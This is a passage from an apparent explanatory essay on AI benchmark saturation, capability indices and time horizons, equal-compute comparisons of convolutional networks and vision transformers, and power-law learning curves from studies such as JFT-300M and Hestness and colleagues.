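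Errors in a benchmark can also make scores plateau, as ImageNet's label errors did. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, contains many tasks whose automatic checks reject working solutions.

### An earlier survey of 3,765 benchmarks

Ott and colleagues had covered far more ground in 2022, with 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language from the website Papers With Code. Most had too short a record to analyse, and only about half had results from three or more dates. For 654 of them the researchers could plot how the best score rose over time. Some benchmarks use several metrics, so this gave 1,079 curves, which a clustering algorithm sorted by shape:

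| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| A plateau, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

Nearly two in five of the curves with a plateau (241 of 619) rose again before the data ended in 2022. This supports the warning that a flat score does not show that a task is solved. Ott and colleagues list three possible reasons for a plateau: the technology has stopped improving, the benchmark has reached its ceiling, or researchers have lost interest in it. The index of Akhtar and colleagues does not account for lost interest, since it uses only the current top five.

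A weakness of both surveys is that they take a benchmark's ceiling from the data. Ott and colleagues expressed each improvement as a share of the total rise from the first record to the last. If a benchmark's records are 60%, 70% and 72%, the two steps count as 83% and 17% of the progress, whether the highest achievable score is 73% or 100%.

### How close the leading models are

Stanford HAI's report describes the leading models as "nearly indistinguishable from one another". One piece of evidence is their ratings on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were rated 1,503, 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481. The range was 22 points, down from about 97 a year earlier. Under the rating formula used in chess, a 97-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, and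 a 22-point lead about 53%.

On MMLU-Pro, which has more than 12,000 questions, the top 15 models scored between 87.0% and 91.2%. The gap between the first and the fifth was 2.6 points, which gives a saturation index of 0.67 with the default settings, just below the high range. With the full test size, that gap is 6.6 standard errors, too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions, but not much larger than the effect of rewording the prompt.

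In the same report, scores are more spread out on a test of calling outside software tools, where the top 15 models span about 21 points.

Stanford HAI also reports that between 2% and 42% of the questions on each of nine benchmarks are invalid, with the highest figure for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The chart labels these percentages "Precision@50", which suggests they are shares of the 50 questions that a statistical method flagged as most suspicious. If so, the error rate for a whole benchmark would be lower.

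### Harder tests and combined scales

Researchers usually respond to saturation by making a harder test. MMLU-Pro, introduced in 2024, offers ten possible answers per question, and models score 16% to 33% lower on it than on MMLU. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. Two years later, the top models' scores were close together again. Humanity's Last Exam may also saturate, since the best models gained 30 points on it in one year.

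Another response is to combine many tests, so that new ones can take over as old ones saturate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

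If α is 4, two hypothetical models with capabilities (C) of 2.0 and 2.5 would score 99.8% and 99.97% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty (D) of 0.5, too close to tell them apart. On a hard benchmark with a difficulty of 2.25, they would score 27% and 73%. Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that took both old and new tests allow the tests to be placed on a common scale.

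The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, while the top ten models at the end of 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, a little over four months of progress. The leaders can therefore be almost level while all of them are improving quickly, which scores on one saturated benchmark would not show.

Epoch AI publishes a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164.

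Such reversals show that one number can't fully describe a model. The argument for using one anyway is that benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

The index also has weaknesses that come from its component benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can get an undeservedly high value by optimising for particular benchmarks. The curve rises to 100%, but errors in a benchmark's answer key can keep scores below that. Ho and colleagues think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

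### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed human experts on software and reasoning tasks and found that the time a person needs strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time human experts need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale closely tracks the logarithm of this horizon (R² = 0.85), so the two measures largely agree on the trend.

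A time horizon has no maximum, but estimating it requires tasks that the best models often fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

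METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. This is partly because longer tasks take more expert time. Just timing one expert attempt at each of 100 week-long tasks would take about two years of work.

The other part is that longer work often has no answer that software can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, explains that reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the results. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. METR therefore added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new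 AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but a task that every model fails is no better for comparing models than one they all pass. The tasks also need human graders, who are slower than software and may disagree.

The time horizon is an uneven measure of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means that a steady doubling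 time does not guarantee steady progress in ability.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

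## Convolutional networks and transformers trained with equal compute

The leading language models get similar scores on many benchmarks, and chance alone could have produced the gaps between the top ImageNet scores in 2022. One possible explanation is that a network's architecture matters little once everyone trains with similar data and compute. Image recognition is a good test of this because researchers have trained two very different architectures, convolutional networks and transformers, on similar images with similar amounts of compute.

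### How the two architectures process an image

A convolutional network passes small filters over the picture. At each position i, a filter multiplies the values x_j in a small neighbourhood, often 3 × 3, by its weights and adds up the results:

y_i = Σ w_(i−j) x_j, summed over positions j close to i.

In a convolutional layer, the weight between two positions depends only on the offset between them, so the same few weights apply everywhere. A filter that detects vertical edges in one corner of an image also detects them in the others. Information from opposite sides of the image is combined only after many layers.

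The vision transformer comes from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the picture into squares, typically of 16 × 16 pixels, and treats each square as a language model treats a token. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 squares. The network turns each square into a list of numbers, adds a learned code for its position, and applies attention:

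y_i = Σ A_ij x_j, summed over all positions j, where A_ij = exp(x_i · x_j) / Σ_k exp(x_i · x_k).

The product x_i · x_j is large when two squares have similar lists. If one square's products with three squares are 2, 1 and 0, the weights A are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. (Real networks first multiply the lists by learned matrices, so that the network can learn which kinds of similarity matter.)

*CoAtNet* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2021) writes both operations in roughly this form to show how they differ. Convolution uses fixed weights, covers a small area and behaves the same way at every position. Attention computes new weights for each picture and covers all of it, but it needs a weight for every pair of squares. Doubling the picture's width and height gives four times as many squares and sixteen times as many pairs.

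Convolution builds in two assumptions about images, that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A transformer has to learn most of this from examples, which is a handicap when there are few of them. With enough examples, having fewer built-in assumptions might be an advantage, since the transformer can also learn relations that a small filter can't easily express.

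### The first comparison

Dosovitskiy and colleagues' results fit this expectation. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, their transformers scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size, and the large transformer did worse than the medium-sized one. The largest models showed their full advantage only when trained on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million labelled images.

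"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" also reports results from training on random subsets of JFT. One of its transformers ran slightly faster than ResNet-50, the standard convolutional network of the time. The transformer did much worse than ResNet-50 after training on 9 million images, but better after training on 90 million or more. A larger transformer and a larger ResNet showed the same pattern.

In a controlled study of 7 ResNets, 6 transformers and 5 hybrids, all pretrained on JFT-300M, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ResNets needed 2 to 4 times as much compute as transformers to reach the same accuracy. The hybrids, which put a transformer on top of a convolutional network, did slightly better than pure transformers at small compute budgets, but the difference vanished at larger ones. The gap was much wider between two models from different projects. A large transformer reached 87.8%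 on ImageNet after 680 core-days (days of work for one processor core) on Google's third-generation AI chips, while a very large ResNet trained on the same images needed 9,900 core-days, nearly fifteen times as many, to reach 87.5%. However, the two models had different training schedules, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues warned that such choices also affect efficiency.

A factor of 2 to 4 is worth a lot of money, but the comparison was with a slightly modified 2015 design. Much of the debate since has been about how well convolutional networks perform when researchers put as much effort into them as into transformers.

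### A new training recipe for an old network

*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) writes a model's accuracy as f(A, T, N), where A is the architecture, T the training procedure and N the noise. Researchers usually train a new architecture with a new procedure but copy the older network's score from an earlier paper, so the comparison changes both A and T.

"ResNet Strikes Back" kept the ResNet-50 architecture and changed only the training procedure. The new procedure blended pairs of training images and trained the network to name both objects, distorted the images in other ways, used a different optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters), and ran for 600 epochs instead of the original 90. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 80.4%. Under the original procedure, tripling the depth to ResNet-152 had added only 2.2 percentage points.

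Some of this gain came from extra compute, since 600 epochs take far more than 90. But a short version of the recipe, with 100 epochs on smaller images, still reached 78.1%. I estimate that this version needs a little over half the arithmetic of the original training, so about two of the four points required no extra compute.

They then compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size. They tuned a 300-epoch recipe for each and trained both networks with both recipes:

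| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| Recipe tuned for DeiT-S | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Either ResNet-50 or the transformer DeiT-S can score higher, depending on the training recipe, so using the same recipe for both doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. When each network gets its own best recipe, DeiT-S leads by half a point. To measure the noise, Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 a hundred times with different random seeds. The scores ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. The half-point lead is far smaller than the difference a change of recipe can make, but it is too large to attribute to the random seed if DeiT-S varies about as much as ResNet-50.

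### A convolutional network redesigned step by step

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) asked which features of a transformer help. They started from ResNet-50 and copied the design choices of Swin-T, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image, but did not add attention. They averaged each result over three training runs.

| Change, in order | Accuracy afterwards |
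|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50 with its original recipe) | 76.1% |
| Training recipe borrowed from vision transformers | 78.8% |
| Layers redistributed, picture cut into squares at the start | 79.5% |
| A separate filter for each channel, wider network | 80.5% |
| Blocks rearranged, filters enlarged from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalisation layers, of a different type | 81.5% |
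| Separate layers for shrinking the picture | 82.0% |

(A channel is one of the many numbers the network keeps for each position. Activation functions are the simple non-linear steps between layers, and normalisation layers rescale the numbers so that they stay in a workable range.)

Swin-T scores 81.3% with about the same amount of arithmetic. The training recipe accounts for 2.7 points of the 5.9-point gain, and the design accounts for the other 3.2. So the architecture did matter here, though not because of attention. Other researchers had already tried each of the steps separately over the previous decade.

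The finished network, ConvNeXt, led Swin by 0.8 points at the smallest size, 0.1 at the next and 0.3 at the one after that. With pretraining on the 14 million images of the full ImageNet collection, it led by 0.6 and 0.3 points at the two sizes where both networks had been tested on images of the standard resolution. Liu and colleagues also built a version with the plain layout of the original vision transformer, and it matched the transformer to within 0.2 points at three sizes. For the smallest, they used a published transformer score of 79.8%, but Wightman and colleagues had got 80.4% from the same transformer with better tuning, so the comparison at that size probably favors the convolutional network slightly.

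### Four billion images

All of these replies concerned models of modest size, so defenders of transformers could argue that the advantage would appear at larger scale. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) tested that argument with NFNet, a convolutional design that some of the same researchers had published two years earlier. They pretrained NFNet models of several sizes on JFT-4B, a set of roughly 4 billion labelled images in 30,000 categories, for between a quarter of an epoch and 8 epochs. Their compute budgets ranged from 400 to 110,000 core hours on Google's fourth-generation TPUs.

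They measured the loss on 130,000 images kept out of training. Plotted against compute with both axes logarithmic, the best results fell on a straight line:

log(loss) = a − b · log(compute), with b positive.

On such a line, each doubling of compute reduces the loss by the same percentage. Researchers had already found this relation for transformers trained on text. The best way to use more compute was to increase the model size and the number of epochs at about the same rate, which was also similar to the result for text.

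The largest network reached 90.3% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, and 90.4% when fine-tuned with several distorted copies of each image. The best NFNet without pretraining on other images had reached 86.8%. The table compares the largest network with the transformers Smith and colleagues chose and with CoAtNet, a family of hybrids that use convolution in the early layers and attention in the later ones. Dai and colleagues report CoAtNet's compute in core-days, converted here to core-hours.

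| Model | Type | Core hours, third-generation chips | Core hours, fourth-generation chips | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | about 250,000 | 110,000 | 90.3% (90.4%) |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 210,000 | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 230,000 | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | over 500,000 | 280,000 | 90.45% |
| CoAtNet-6 | Hybrid | 158,000 | not given | 90.45% |
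| CoAtNet-7 | Hybrid | 482,000 | not given | 90.88% |

Smith and colleagues used published accuracies for the transformers instead of training them, and estimated how long the training would have taken on the newer chips. (They print the NFNet figure for the older chips as 250 hours, which must be a typo for 250,000.) The transformers and hybrids were also trained on a slightly smaller dataset, JFT-3B.

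On the newer chips, the convolutional network needs a little less compute than the two transformers with similar scores, but on the older chips it needs a little more. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised NFNet for the newer chips. A 10% or 20% lead in compute therefore depends on the hardware, and this evidence supports only a rough tie.

"ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale" concludes that compute and data are the most important influences on the performance of a "sensibly designed" model, and that there is no strong evidence that transformers beat convolutional networks in a fair comparison. The evidence for a tie has two weaknesses. The paper plots the straight line relating loss to compute for convolutional networks only, with no matching loss figures for transformers on the same images. Its direct comparison relies on ImageNet scores above 90%, but according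 to the recent recount of ImageNet's labels, a model that gave only correct answers would score 87.9%. A saturated benchmark would probably show a tie even if one architecture had learned somewhat more.

### Equal tuning in other fields

In other areas of deep learning, large reported gains have also shrunk when researchers tuned all the competing methods with equal care.

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven versions of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by training one network to fool another. The versions differed mainly in the formula for the loss, and nearly all used the same architecture. The paper tried 100 random settings of each version's training options on each data set and scored the results by a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. No version was best on every data set. The version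 that scored best on photographs of faces, with 30.0 against 65.6 for the worst, came last on handwritten digits, with 20.3 against 6.7 for the best. With more attempts at tuning, a method that was worse on average could beat a better one.

Lucic and colleagues write that most models can reach similar scores. This overstates the similarity, since one score on faces is more than twice another. Their evidence better supports the narrower point that a single best score is a poor basis for ranking methods when the number of attempts behind it isn't reported.

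The clearest case is metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, for example to find other photographs of the same product. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found papers that reported more than double the accuracy of a 2006 method. Some had compared a new method on a stronger network with old methods on a weaker one. On a benchmark of bird photographs, the stronger network scored 48.7% before any metric learning, and the weaker one 41.1%. Most papers had also chosen their settings by looking at the test set.

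Musgrave and colleagues tested 14 methods on the same network, tuned each with 50 rounds of automatic search on separate data, and averaged ten runs. On the bird benchmark, the 2006 method had the highest share of correct nearest matches, 68.1%. On cars it reached 81.8%, against 85.5% for the best newer method, and on products 73.1% against 76.2%. So in 13 years, the best result had improved by about three or four points on two of the three benchmarks.

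Those studies held the network fixed and varied the training objective. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) instead tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer architecture in one codebase and found that many brought no improvement. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer changes and larger language models. Each version had 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on the same 23 billion tokens, and the arithmetic per training step differed by at most 0.13% between versions. The models were scored by their average accuracy on twelve benchmarks.

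Zhao and colleagues tested 19 changes (their count of 20 modifications includes the unmodified model). Seven made no difference beyond the noise between runs, six seemed to help and six seemed to hurt. After a correction for testing so many changes at once, two helped and five hurt. The better of the two helpful changes raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 49.2%.

Zhao and colleagues trained every version with the same recipe, a standard one for the unmodified model. The experiment with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S suggests that this favours the unmodified model, so a few of the failed changes might have helped with separately tuned recipes. They also estimated the noise from only three runs, which makes the weaker of the two successes uncertain. They tested only changes within the transformer and left out state-space models, which read text in order and update a fixed-size memory instead of comparing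 every pair of tokens. Their result therefore doesn't show whether state-space models, or hybrids of these and transformers, can match a transformer at equal compute.

### Where the architecture still matters

The ties above are in final accuracy, among well-designed networks trained with a lot of compute. Design still affects how much compute a network needs, how well it performs with limited data, and whether it can train at all.

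In the table of large image models, the hybrid CoAtNet-6 matches ViT-G/14's ImageNet score with less than a third of the compute. But ViT-G/14 uses a lot of compute for a transformer at that level of accuracy. SoViT, a transformer with an optimised shape that came out two years later, scores within 0.15 points of it with less than half the compute. Compared with SoViT, CoAtNet-6 saves about 30%. That is worthwhile for anyone paying for the training run, and it is in line with the finding of Hestness and colleagues that a better architecture shifts the learning curve without changing its slope.

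An equal-compute comparison can also favour different networks depending on whether compute is measured as arithmetic or as training time. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (Brock, De and colleagues, 2021) introduced NFNet, whose largest standard model does nearly eight times as much arithmetic per image as EfficientNet-B7, an earlier convolutional network. Yet both take about 1.4 seconds per training step on Google's chips, because the chips handle NFNet's dense operations much more efficiently. NFNet scores 86.0% and EfficientNet-B7 84.7%.

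With limited data, the differences between architectures are larger. Dai and colleagues built five networks of similar size and compute: an all-convolution network, a pure transformer and three mixtures of the two. They trained each on ImageNet and on JFT, without the usual methods for preventing memorisation. On ImageNet, the networks with more convolution generally had a smaller gap between training and test results, and the pure transformer did far worse than the rest. On JFT, the order largely reversed. The all-convolution network learned JFT least well, and the two best networks were mixtures with convolution at the start and attention at the end.

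The chosen mixture became CoAtNet. Pretrained on about 13 million images, it reached 88.56% on ImageNet, while the largest transformer that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained needed 300 million images to reach 88.55%. CoAtNet's design made up for having 1/23 as much data, although newer training methods also helped. The JFT result is evidence against a complete tie between convolution and attention on large data sets, but it is limited because each network made only three passes over the data, while Smith and colleagues' best model made eight.

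An architecture can also fail to train at larger scale. Most convolutional networks before NFNet used batch normalisation, which rescales each number in the network by its average and spread over the group of images the network is processing. When Brock and colleagues tried it in their own design, their two largest test models would not train stably. They suspect that it clashed with the low-precision arithmetic they needed to fit those models into memory. They removed the normalisation and limited each update to a small fraction of the size of the weights it changes. These changes let their design grow to the sizes at which Smith and colleagues later compared it with transformers.

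Zhao and colleagues found the same problem in language models. When they retested twelve of their changes at 3 billion parameters, training broke down with three of them. One of the three was the second of the two changes that had clearly helped at 1.2 billion. It failed in all three attempts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Smith and colleagues partly allow for this, because by "sensibly designed" they mean a network that is expressive enough and trains stably. Their claim that data and compute matter most therefore applies only after someone has designed such a network.

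### What equal accuracy leaves open

Two models with the same ImageNet score may fail on the same images or on quite different ones. Banko and Brill observed that the mistakes of different algorithms became more alike with more text. This suggests that large models fail on much the same images, but confirming this requires checking each model's answers.

Models with nearly equal pre-training scores can also differ in accuracy after fine-tuning. Two of the mixed networks in the CoAtNet study reached 34.40% and 34.36% accuracy on JFT, but after fine-tuning on ImageNet, the one with more convolution scored 82.4% and the other 81.8%. Smith and colleagues likewise found that the network with the lowest loss on JFT was not always the best on ImageNet after fine-tuning. At a fixed training budget, slightly larger networks with slightly less training did better after fine-tuning.

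The widest gap of this kind is in the language models that Zhao and colleagues trained. One change, sigmoid attention, gives each pair of tokens its own weight A_ij between 0 and 1, so the weights no longer have to add up to 1. Its loss was only 2.4% higher than the unmodified model's, but its average accuracy on the twelve benchmarks was 16 points lower. Another change raised the loss by 3.0% and lowered accuracy by 6 points. Loss is a more sensitive measure than accuracy for most purposes, as the first section explained, but different architectures with similar losses can differ greatly in ability.

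There is some evidence that the two architectures learn similar things in different ways. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a trained vision transformer had learned similar position embeddings for patches close together in the image, and that the embeddings reflected the grid's rows and columns. Some attention heads in its early layers attended only to nearby patches, much as a small filter does. The transformer had therefore learned from data part of what is built into a convolutional network. Other heads in the same layers attended to most of the image, which a 3 × 3 filter in an early layer cannot do.

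Differences in ImageNet accuracy can also mislead, because they may not carry over to other datasets. Wightman and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of ResNet-50 on five other image datasets, one pretrained with the old training recipe and one with their best new recipe. The new recipe had raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 points, but it changed accuracy on the other five datasets by between 0 and 0.7 points.

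## Three hundred times more images, and the shape of the learning curve

Well-designed image networks perform about equally well when they train on similar data with similar compute. The best networks grew from fewer than ten layers in 2012 to more than a hundred a few years later, but researchers still pretrained most of them on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. In 2017 a team at Google pretrained networks on 300 million images.

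### What JFT-300M added

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, took these images from JFT-300M, Google's private collection of pictures from across the web. Software, rather than people, derived more than a billion labels from web pages, the links between them and user feedback, according to Gupta (2017), in *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, and a filter kept the 375 million that seemed most reliable. About 20% of those are still wrong. For example, the software confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. The 18,291 categories also vary widely in size, with more than 2 million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors.

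The researchers pretrained a 101-layer ResNet on these images and fine-tuned it for other tasks. Their main test was object detection on the COCO benchmark, where a program has to draw a box around every object in a photograph and name it.

The score is average precision, or AP. The program gives each box a confidence, and the scorer goes through the boxes from most to least confident. A box is correct if it overlaps enough with a real object of its category. At each correct box, the scorer records the share of boxes so far that were correct. AP is the average of these shares, counting a 0 for each object the program never finds. For example, if the photographs contain two dogs and the program's three dog boxes are right, wrong and right, in order of confidence, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the AP is 0.83. COCO averages AP over 80 categories and ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%,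 then multiplies by 100.

| Task | Pretrained on ImageNet | On JFT-300M | On ImageNet, then JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects, COCO (AP) | 34.3 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Detecting objects, PASCAL VOC (AP at 50% overlap) | 76.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| Outlining objects, PASCAL VOC (mean overlap) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| Locating people's joints, COCO (AP) | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

Scores rose on every task, despite the noisy labels. But JFT-300M has about 230 times as many images as ImageNet's training set, nearly eight doublings, and each doubling added only about 0.3 points of AP on COCO.

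To see how the gain depended on the amount of data, Sun and colleagues drew random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images, pretrained a fresh network on each for four epochs, and then fine-tuned each network. The scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points.

This line partly reflects compute. With four epochs each, the network trained on 300 million images made thirty times as many updates as the one trained on 10 million. Other results in the paper suggest that this matters a good deal. On a held-out part of COCO, a network pretrained on 30 million JFT images scored 31.9, while one pretrained on ImageNet scored 34.5 with 1/25 as many images, each seen about 150 times. Longer training would probably have raised the scores on the small subsets and made the line less steep. The network trained on all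 300 million images was also still improving when Sun and colleagues stopped. It scored 35.0 after 1.3 epochs, 36.1 after 2.6 and 36.8 after four. The four epochs took two months on 50 GPUs.

The size of the network also mattered. Pretraining on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet raised the COCO score of the 50-layer ResNet by 1.87 points and that of the 152-layer ResNet by 3. A network with more parameters can learn more from 300 million images, while ImageNet is too small to make full use of the extra parameters. Sun and colleagues give this as the main reason detection scores leveled off at 100 million Flickr photographs in an earlier study, which used the smaller AlexNet and VGG networks. The Flickr labels were also noisier, so the comparison is inconclusive.

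The number of categories mattered much less. Of two networks trained on 30 million images each, the one that learned only about 1,000 ImageNet-like categories scored 31.2, and the one that learned all 18,291 scored 31.9.

### Power laws in four fields

In the same year, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured learning curves more systematically in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), which covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field they shuffled a large training set and cut it into portions, each about twice as large as the last. For each portion they searched for the model size that did best on a fixed validation set, so that the model would not be too small for the data. The search took about 50 years of processor time.

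Beyond a minimum amount of data, the errors followed a power law. With a term for the error floor, the general form is

error = floor + a · n^(−b),

where n is the number of training examples, a sets the height of the curve and b its steepness. Only the second term, the reducible error, shrinks as data grows. To halve it, one has to multiply n by a factor k for which k^(−b) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/b). That is 4 times the data if b is 0.5, about 10 times if b is 0.3, and 1,024 times if b is 0.1.

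Suppose a model has an error of 25% after a million examples, 5 percentage points of which no amount of data can remove, and b is 0.3. Its error falls to about 15% with 10 million examples, 10% with 100 million and 7.5% with a billion. Each tenfold increase in data reduces the error by half as much as the one before.

Theory at the time mostly predicted that b would be 0.5 or 1, but Hestness and colleagues found smaller values in almost every case. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

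| Error measure | b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 0.488 | 4 times |
| ImageNet, top-1 error | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition, wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| German–English translation, wrong tokens | 0.128 | about 220 times |
| Predicting the next character, loss | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word, loss | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |

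The two ImageNet rows come from the same networks, so b depends on the measure as well as on the task. The low values for language may also partly result from the fitting. Hestness and colleagues fitted these curves without a floor, but the loss can't fall to zero because no model can predict every next word. For example, an invented loss of 2 + 4n^(−0.3) falls from 3.0 to 2.5 between n = 100 and n = 1,000, and a formula without a floor would give b as 0.08 instead of 0.3.

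Within a field, changing the architecture moved the curve up or down but left b almost the same. For word prediction, three recurrent networks (which read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward) had values of b within about 1% of each other, although one used a quite different internal design. The values for two speech recognisers with different designs were equally close.

If b stays the same, a better design has the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed factor. Switching to another optimiser lowered the loss of the character models by about 5%. At b = 0.094, that equals the effect of 1.7 times as much text, but at b = 0.3 it would equal the effect of only 1.2 times as much. The same percentage improvement therefore saves more data in fields where b is small and adding data lowers the loss slowly.

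It is doubtful that the exponent is constant in general. The networks tested in each field had similar designs, and none was a transformer. Banko and Brill's four algorithms changed rank as the text grew, which could not happen if all four had the same exponent b and no error floor. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (Vigl, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case from particle physics, in which Batson and Kahn found that exponents differed between classifiers and that the classifiers' ranking could change as the data grew.

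Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, gives a reason why the data might fix the shape of the curve. In his simplest model, a learner meets situations at random and masters each one the first time it appears. Its error is the chance that the next situation is new. If situation k turns up with probability p_k, the error after n examples is

error = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^n.

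If all situations are equally common, the error falls exponentially and is soon close to zero. If a few are common and very many are rare, with p_k proportional to 1/k^(1+c), the error follows a power law with b = c/(1 + c). When c = 1, b is 0.5, but when c = 1/9, b falls to 0.1 because rare situations make up much more of the total.

This fits datasets such as JFT-300M, which has millions of images of flowers and only a handful of train conductors. But the model leaves out generalisation, because in it a learner that has mastered one situation knows nothing about similar ones. Novikov also shows that three different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so a power law in the data does not confirm this explanation.

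### Why a logarithm and a power law can fit the same points

Hestness and colleagues thought it curious that Sun and colleagues had found a logarithmic relationship, but the two results are compatible. A power law n^(−b) equals e^(−b·ln n), which is close to 1 − b·ln n when b·ln n is small, and that is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Sun and colleagues' subsets span a factor of 30, whose natural logarithm is only 3.4, so b·ln n stays small across them if b is small.

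The invented curves below cover the same range, with n in units of 10 million images. They differ by at most 0.2 points up to 300 million images.

| Images | Power law: 60 − 32·n^(−0.1) | Logarithm: 28.2 + 6.2·log₁₀ n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 28.0 | 28.2 |
| 30 million | 31.3 | 31.2 |
| 100 million | 34.6 | 34.4 |
| 300 million | 37.2 | 37.4 |
| 10 billion | 44.0 | 46.8 |
| 1 trillion | 49.9 | 59.2 |
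| 10 trillion | 52.0 | 65.4 |

The logarithmic curve has no upper limit. The fitted power law approaches 60, but four points with ordinary noise cannot determine that limit precisely. A slightly different b would fit almost as well and raise or lower the limit by several points.

In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) measured how such mistakes affect estimates of how many images to collect. They trained ResNets on parts of ImageNet and fitted four formulas to the scores, including a power law and a logarithm. The networks needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Even when fitted with 600,000 images, the formulas were off by 1 to 6 points of accuracy at 900,000, and by 120,000 to 310,000 in the number of images needed. The curve is so flat there that a small error in the score becomes a large error in the number of images. In the invented logarithm above,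 one point of score corresponds to 45% more images.

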